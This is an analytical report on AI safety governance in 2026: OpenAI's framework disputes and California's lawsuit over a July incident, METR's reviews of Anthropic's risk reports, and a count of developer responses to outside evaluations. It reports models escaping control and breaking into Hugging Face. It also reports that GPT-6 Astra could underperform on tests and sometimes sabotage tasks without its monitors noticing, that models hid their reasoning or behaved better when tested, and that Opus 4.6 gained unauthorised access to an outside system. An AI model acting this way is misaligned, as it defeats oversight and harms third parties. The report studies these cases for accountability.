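On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the July incident. It slowed Astra's launch, then released the model on September 3 with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch called Astra the company's "first model" to reach that level. This implies that OpenAI did not consider either of the July models Critical, but the overview did not explain why, so it did not answer Wildeford's question.

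The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on Astra, stopping internal jobs that did not meet its new safeguards until they complied. This was narrower than halting all development. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had "specified" the necessary standards, which a company could do quickly, so a short or partial pause may have been enough to keep the promise.

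Johnston also returned to the February dispute, asking "So where are the safeguards now". Nolan had reported that the July models worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High. The misalignment safeguards therefore seem to have been required even on OpenAI's reading of the clause.

This is harder for OpenAI to answer than the question about Critical. The California Attorney General's Office reports in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In February, the company admitted that its monitoring of internal use was not designed to stop harm as it happened. OpenAI may have monitored the July tests differently, but whatever it was using did not alert it in time.

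Making a safeguard depend on an ability OpenAI cannot measure is dangerous, because the company may discover that the model has the ability only when something goes wrong. OpenAI could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy before the incident, but that lack of evidence is an example of the danger.

OpenAI wrote that its framework required internal safeguards for Astra because of the model's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously". These were the same two conditions it had applied in February, and it had now found that a model met both. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. It also monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, with a system that alerts people who can stop a job.

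Whether the July models were Critical is a matter of judgement. The threshold is clearly vague, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many systems count as "many". OpenAI also confirmed that its safeguards were weak when it wrote that it had introduced strict controls to fix vulnerabilities "that the incident brought to light". Both problems mattered, because a Critical rating should have stopped development and better safeguards might have prevented the incident or ended it sooner.

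OpenAI did not answer the critics' question about the threshold, at least at first. It later changed its practice on safeguards but attributed the change to the incident, not to criticism, so this is not a documented response to the critics. The incident alone would probably have made the company act.

### September: the missing risk tiers

On May 28, OpenAI had published a separate document that it said was its official framework under California's SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI assesses cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three risk tiers for every category except manipulation, with Tier 3 the most dangerous.

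On September 14 Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the models it had released since: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the system cards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the law. It objected most to the lack of an assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had brought to public attention.

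OpenAI's wording is more qualified than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So it seems to have committed to using the tiers in its decisions, with some room for exceptions.

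OpenAI did not clearly promise to publish the tiers. It wrote that it records the results of its assessments in a model report and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere. It equates the model report with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A system card without tiers therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI assigned them privately or never used them.

How much the missing tiers matter depends on the category.

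| Category | Tiers defined in May | Closest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Effect of leaving out the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High matches Tier 2, and Critical closely matches Tier 3 | Small, since readers can translate |
| CBRN | Three | High closely matches Tier 2 | Small, for the same reason |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None, since OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 | No tier to leave out |
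| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, apart from AI self-improvement | Large |

OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating for hacking, so readers would have learned almost nothing new from a "Tier 3" label. The Midas Project's complaint about manipulation, as Fortune described it, cannot succeed because OpenAI had not defined any manipulation tiers to assign.

For loss of control, however, OpenAI published relevant evidence about Astra but no overall rating. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting them. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. More reassuringly, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol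 in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

OpenAI defines a Tier 2 model as one that has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across various kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning. A reader could argue that Astra fits this definition. OpenAI could answer that Astra is still in Tier 1 because "sometimes" evading its monitors is not "reliably" evading them. The lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't settle this, because the tiers mainly describe what a model can do, and a well-behaved model may still be able to evade its monitors.

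As in the 2025 reports that Stein-Perlman criticised, OpenAI published relevant results but did not connect them to a conclusion. This omission matters more than it did in 2025 because SB 53 treats loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments. OpenAI could argue that the alignment and monitoring sections of Astra's card are such a summary, and they may well satisfy the law even without a tier.

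The May document does not support Nolan and Forlini's further claim that OpenAI had committed itself to different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promised "appropriate" measures and said it would not deploy a model whose remaining risk was too high, but it did not list the safeguards each tier requires. Rating Astra as Tier 2 for loss of control would therefore not have triggered any particular precaution.

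This makes the omission less likely to have affected Astra's release. It also makes the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 easier to comply with than its voluntary framework, under which a High or Critical rating triggers specific duties. If the Attorney General can enforce only the newer document, the law may not cover the promises critics care about most, such as the promise to halt development.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it was complying with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI (2026) had described the newer framework similarly when announcing it in May.

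OpenAI's reported statement does not explain why the tiers were missing. OpenAI was treating its framework as a description of its existing practice, but SB 53 also requires the company to follow it. If OpenAI does use the tiers, it could publish the results with little effort. If it does not, the framework describes a process that doesn't exist, and the state might call that misleading. OpenAI's best defence may be the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", but it did not rely on that phrase in its statement.

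OpenAI updated the Astra card several times that month. On September 9, it added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests. After Fortune's article, it corrected some health scores and added information about other products. None of the six entries in the card's change log up to September 29 adds a tier.

The omission counts as confirmed, although OpenAI's qualified wording makes a violation harder to prove. The omission was important for loss-of-control risks but fairly trivial for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI disputed the accusation and did not correct the system cards. A few weeks earlier, according to Fortune, the company had argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

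### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit centres on the July incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

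The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This is close to what the Midas Project had been arguing since February. But the first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. A court could therefore find that OpenAI broke its safety promises without deciding whether it violated SB 53.

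Bonta may have chosen the older laws for practical reasons. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge any misleading assurance OpenAI gave the public without relying on the cautious wording of the May framework. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

The penalties also differ. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. A single defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe that much. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the total could be small or very large depending on how the court counts violations.

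The suit is also a test of how much the state can learn about accidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint gives only the state's side, and a court may disagree.

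SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents, since the 15-day rule generally applies only when a loss of control causes injury or damage. Many of them may have been harmless, but even a harmless incident can show that a safeguard has failed, and regulators would learn more from such failures before a serious accident than after one. Singer and colleagues argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen the system for evaluating models.

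OpenAI said in an August 26 report that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. If it has, it may already have made some of the changes Bonta wants a court to order. Outsiders cannot easily check this, just as they cannot check whether OpenAI privately gave Astra a tier for loss of control. As Attorney General, Bonta could use a subpoena to find out.

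## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has voluntarily shared unpublished evidence with METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion each time, but twice found that Anthropic had not given enough evidence for it.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Main disagreement |
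|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal files, written answers, interviews | A model might hide bad intentions without planning to |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other materials | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Report and some unpublished materials | A staff survey proved very little |
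| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July | Full report only | Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's models as of July | Full report and extensive internal data | The models may already have crossed a threshold |

### October 2025: the pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind for practice, before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not fully negligible". It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

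Anthropic considered nine forms of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, planting hidden flaws in code and distorting decisions inside a government. It made three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

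METR began reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on August 20. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the materials METR received, including the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR knew of every technique that would make the model much more capable. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistency.

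Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of training that rewarded or punished a model's written reasoning. Such training is a concern because developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intent, and the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised some sections of its report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

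This confirmed mistake was fairly important because it weakened the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic's documented response was to issue a correction. Readers of the published report could not have discovered the mistake, and METR would have missed it too if it had accepted the first answer.

METR's main disagreement was about the same claim. Anthropic had argued that a model could keep its motives secret only by working out a strategy without writing any of it down. METR replied that a model might not need a strategy, because training could make it instinctive not to mention certain goals. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, mainly because of the model's limited abilities.

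Some of METR's smaller objections were about logic. Anthropic had treated the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, which seems right, since a very capable model may also be easy to trick. METR also suggested that Opus 4 might do hour-long programming tasks reliably if someone ran it a thousand times and took the most common answer, but did not think this made sabotage likely, because the method would be expensive and impractical.

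An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review listed 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. At least 12 of the original 23, more than half, are therefore missing from the published review. METR wrote that Anthropic had addressed many of them in its report.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the passages it had redacted from the public version. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, since they covered matters such as training methods that competitors could use. But it recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about the difference in computing power between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate, although METR could not verify it.

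### March 2026: two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one that Anthropic had written by February 11 and a revision that METR received on March 3. METR advised readers to use the February review because that review assessed the report "as originally received".

Publishing both reviews was an improvement on the pilot because it lets anyone check what the developer got wrong at first. If a developer can fix its report before a review appears, the public sees a good report and a mild review, and learns little about how well the developer assesses risk on its own.

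METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed most about how much Anthropic could learn from its alignment tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which is also why Apollo Research had given no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there might be more.

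The revision does not seem to have depended on a new body of evidence. METR's review of the February version drew on Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, and METR's own measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete. METR also had early results from several unreleased tests. It listed the same public sources for the March version, and for both reviews it saw five unpublished passages of the report. An appendix to each review sets out the differences between the two.

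METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to resemble the March version, though not necessarily word for word. It promised another review if other changes affected its opinion. This suggests a correction on the response scale, but METR's expectation is weaker evidence than a statement by Anthropic. METR's worry about the alignment tests is a judgement, although the minor misbehaviour it already knew about gives the worry some support.

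METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was somewhat weaker than it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a hacking test. Testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet.

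The January incident does not contradict METR, which was referring to public use. But Anthropic did not find it until August, so the lack of known incidents in March was partly because nobody had looked for them. In July, Anthropic reported three other incidents after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the January incident in a batch it had missed, which it noticed while preparing transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

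### May 2026: the staff survey

METR's third review covered the danger that models will automate enough research and development to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued, based partly on a survey of its employees, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to do this. Mowshowitz had already objected to the survey question in the model's system card.

METR concluded that the evidence in the original report was inadequate and that, based on that evidence alone, it "would likely disagree with the report's conclusion". It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

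Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If this was the survey of 16 employees in the system card, and the missing answer was to the main question, the result was 0 of 15 instead of 0 of 16. This mistake hardly matters compared with the small sample size. Even with a random sample of staff, 0 of 16 would be statistically compatible with about 17 percent of all employees answering yes, and 0 of 15 with about 18 percent.

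METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, change the framing and offer more finely graded answers. The last change would help with Mowshowitz's objection to the yes-or-no question. METR also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give an earlier warning.

Anthropic had also overlooked what might happen before full automation, a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. If a model could instantly do 90 percent of every researcher's work, each researcher could in principle work ten times as fast. A survey about replacement would not show this speedup, because the model could not replace any of them.

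METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By May, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. Anthropic had none of this evidence in February. It reached a conclusion that was probably right before it had good evidence for it, much as OpenAI had with o1-preview.

Anthropic revised the section, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. At one point, METR's web page said that METR expected the public report to change accordingly. Another copy of the page has a footnote in place of that sentence, so the expectation alone is poor evidence that a correction was published.

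The miscount is confirmed but trivial. That the survey was weak is a judgement, though a well-supported one, and it mattered because METR would probably have rejected the conclusion without outside evidence. By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its research and tracking at least one early indicator, which is close to what METR had recommended. This counts as a change in practice, but Anthropic may have needed those figures anyway for its revised threshold.

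### Who controls what METR publishes

Anthropic's powers over the text of METR's reviews have varied. A developer with a right of veto can block publication of a review, whereas one with a right of redaction can only remove passages.

| METR's work | Anthropic's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | To review the text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
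| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | To review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | To veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, some minor rewording |
| Research assessment, November 2026 | To redact unpublished information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the most direct influence on the wording of the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and the agreed text went into Anthropic's system card. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one employee, and had ten working days to run a few tests itself. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its page and noted that the work was unpaid.

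On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outsiders would therefore examine this information and publish their conclusions.

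Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company can no longer veto their findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Giving up the veto is a meaningful concession, even though Anthropic had let METR publish critical reviews before. The public might not know about a blocked review, so published reviews are not proof that a veto was never used. A company with broad redaction rights can still leave readers with a conclusion and little evidence for it. To partly protect against this, METR is allowed to say whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

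### October 2026: "far from adequate"

METR's fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out five days after the announcement but was done under older terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely",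 so it needs all four to reach "very unlikely".

The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. For illustration, suppose a reader starts out thinking that hidden misalignment is as likely as not, and that each argument on its own divides the odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:81, a chance of about 1 percent. If all four share the same weakness, together they may be worth little more than one argument, which would leave a chance of about 25 percent. Readers therefore need to know about such overlaps to judge the combined case.

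METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had also relied on Opus 4's limited capabilities in the pilot review. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and by August Anthropic already had a more capable model that it had not released. If models become capable enough to do serious harm, Anthropic will have to rely on evidence about their intentions, which METR found inadequate.

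Anthropic had the right to block this review but did not do so. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter any conclusion. Their criticism is a judgement about the strength of an argument, not a confirmed problem like the pilot's incorrect answer. It still matters because Anthropic wrote the report to persuade outsiders that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly corrected the August report, which counts as silence so far on the response scale, although only a few weeks have passed.

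### November 2026: just under a factor of two

METR's fifth review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered the other main part of the August report. The reviewers had Anthropic's private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

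Anthropic had judged in August that its models had not crossed the AI research threshold. The part at issue was a doubling in the speed of AI progress. A developer can cross that threshold well before a catastrophe becomes likely, so METR could think, without contradiction, that the risk was low and that Anthropic should perhaps have given the warning.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's early indicators.

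Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. In Anthropic's example, doubling the normal speed means 81-fold growth in a year, and 1.97 times the normal speed would mean about 76-fold growth. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In the public report, Anthropic had admitted that it was less confident than before that its models were below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted at the time that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. A careful reader could therefore have guessed that the speed-up was large, but could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold.

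METR could compare the two versions, so the gap between them is a confirmed problem. Whether the models had crossed the threshold remains a matter of judgement. Crossing it would have made Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development relevant, but neither would have required the company to stop in a close race with a careless competitor. The problem therefore matters more for trust in Anthropic's reports than for what the company would have had to do. No correction of the public wording has been documented so far.

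METR published a second document that day about the pace of research in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the doubled rate of improvement.

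In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

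Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If AI progress is becoming dangerously fast, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, so commercial interest and public safety favour the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers would especially want to see such evidence for themselves.

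### What a reader could find without access

Some of the best criticism did not require inside access, because an outsider can check whether a conclusion follows from the published evidence as well as an insider can. Mowshowitz had only Anthropic's system card when he found a serious flaw in the staff survey, about three months before METR published its own objections. METR also pointed out a miscounted answer, but that was less important.

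Anthropic's public reports have also become more revealing. In the August report, it disclosed several mistakes in its training and security. Mowshowitz's review includes a section heading about exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". In 2025 METR had to ask privately to learn about that kind of training pressure, but a year later the information was public. The disclosure is progress, though it also suggests that Anthropic had not solved the underlying problem.

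METR's access to unpublished information mattered most when Anthropic's public account was incomplete or mistaken, as with the private estimate of the research speed-up. In the October 2026 review, METR also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and came away with a lower opinion of one of the company's safeguards than it would have formed from the published evidence alone. A reader of the public report might have agreed with Anthropic for reasons that METR knew were weaker than they looked.

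### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not other developers did.

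Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The most serious objection was the personal closeness between METR's staff and AI company employees. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised the disclosure but argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

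Gyges also objected to METR's size, its finances and its lack of authority:

- METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.
- METR received $10 million through a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. That organisation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
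- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

These objections differ in strength. Gyges suspects that RAND's donors always meant the $10 million for METR, but admits that this cannot be proved. Free access to models is partly unavoidable, because nobody can test a model without using it. But Karnofsky's connection is closer than the chain of grants suggests, since he was also one of the four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

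The point about size is stronger, because six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company of thousands. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also set a larger goal of assessing the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. Limited capacity already affected the pilot review, in which METR completed only one interview.

Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is probably the most serious problem. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires a public company that dismisses its auditor to hire another. Ending METR's reviews might damage Anthropic's reputation, but no comparable rule would require it to accept another reviewer.

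METR's record gives some evidence both for and against its independence from Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all five reviews, which is consistent with either a friendly reviewer or an honest one who found that the risk really was low. METR published some of its harshest criticism while Anthropic still had a veto, and an evaluator that only wanted to please the company is unlikely to have called its report "far from adequate". But these reviews cannot show how METR would behave if it thought Anthropic should stop training a model.

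Nobody at METR seems to have answered Gyges point by point. Nine days later, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can "read our reports and form their own views". Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

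Cotra also doubted that "verifying" a developer's claims was the right goal yet, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thought evaluators should instead investigate the main questions about risk themselves. In Cotra's view, METR came close to this standard in August, when it investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

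Letting readers check the evidence is a good answer to the problem of social ties, because they then do not need to know who is friends with whom. It works only if the developer allows the evidence to be published. Six weeks after Cotra's article, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic's research without most of its best evidence. Nobody outside the two organisations can repeat an analysis of the redacted data. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, had said in October that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

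Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does this work unpaid, which fits the financial part reasonably well. The operational part is harder to meet because METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, though an evaluator could hardly get such deep access any other way.

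Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage and make Anthropic less dependent on METR's judgement, but the problem of Anthropic choosing its own evaluators would remain.

The federal government has also taken up the idea of outside auditors. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". As Anthropic describes it, the accord is a promise by the companies, and Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR may already fulfill it. To meet Gyges's main objections, the government would also have to decide who counts as independent, who pays the auditors and what happens when a company wants them to leave.

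## How often developers publicly respond to outside findings

Well-known disputes may not be typical, since companies are more likely to answer critics whom journalists quote. On November 18, 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a much broader count by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They collected findings from outside evaluations of advanced AI models and looked for public evidence that companies or governments had responded. Of the findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 86 percent had no adequate response that the company publicly tied to the finding.

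### From 449 reports to 25 responses

Casper and his colleagues started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages.

| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
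| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and credited response | 25 | 14% |

The first filter removed 909 findings. It kept only those that rested on empirical evidence and pointed to a credible safety hazard, as judged by developers' own safety frameworks. If a tester reported that a model had failed a hacking test, for example, that finding would be removed because it is reassuring. Results that don't name the model would also be removed. The British government's institute once tested four leading models and published its findings without naming them, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), so readers could not check whether the developers responded.

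Using the developers' own frameworks is fair to them because they have already accepted that these hazards matter. But if developers dropped a risk from their frameworks, a count like this would no longer include findings about it.

The Belfer Center team set its criteria for significant risk in advance, so it could not adjust them after seeing which findings companies had ignored. The criteria excluded only 32 of the 211 adverse findings. The share of all 211 without a response would be 88 percent if none of those 32 had received one, and 73 percent if all of them had.

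The definition of a response matters more, and it excludes even a convincing rebuttal. Suppose a university finds a prompt that makes Larkspur's model, Heron, explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Larkspur's response counts if it blocks such requests and credits the university in its release notes, but not if it adds the same filter and writes only that it has "improved safety".

A developer's response can be real and still not meet this definition. Meta, for instance, acknowledged the limits of its hacking tests but used the same method again. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports led to a documented correction, but Anthropic corrected a report rather than changing a model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.

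The study documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding government action. This was partly a matter of timing. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 34 months into the 42-month study period, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in the final month.

The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. The small number of binding actions gives this some support, since a company could usually leave a published warning unanswered without breaking any rule. But without outside tests, the public would depend even more on what companies chose to reveal, so the better remedy is probably to require companies to answer the findings.

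### Does 86 percent mean that companies did nothing?

The 86 percent figure is the share of problems for which companies did not report and credit an adequate fix. It probably overstates how often they did nothing, mainly because they may fix problems quietly. If developers had fixed half of the 179 problems, or about 90, they would have made about 65 fixes quietly in addition to the 25 they credited to outsiders. That is quite possible, since companies have reasons to avoid admitting faults. The figure therefore cannot show that developers ignored most of the findings.

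*Unmitigated?* (2026), another recent count, has the same weakness. It examined how the world's largest companies disclose and manage AI risks, and its authors thought that relying on public documents had probably led them to underestimate what companies do. They invited corrections from the 178 companies for which they had contact details. This is a sensible way to find fixes that companies haven't announced, though companies can exaggerate in private too.

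Researchers could also take the tests behind the 154 unanswered findings and repeat them on the companies' current models. If a problem had disappeared, the company might have fixed it deliberately, or the newer model might just be better in general.

Several other limits also make 86 percent too high as a measure of inaction:

- Coders had to judge whether a response was "proportionate". Two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no judgements, so some error is likely here as well. If the coders had wrongly rejected responses to a quarter of the 154 findings, the share without a response would fall to about 65 percent.
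- A finding from August 2026 had less than four months to draw a response before the study appeared.
- Some findings may not have needed a new response, for example because the company had already added safeguards after its own tests.
- If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the company fixes it before anyone publishes, the finding may never enter the count.

A company might also ignore a finding because it thinks the test was bad. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. The criticism is fair, but such tests usually make a model look less capable than it is, so the flaw is a better reason to doubt reassuring results than alarming ones.

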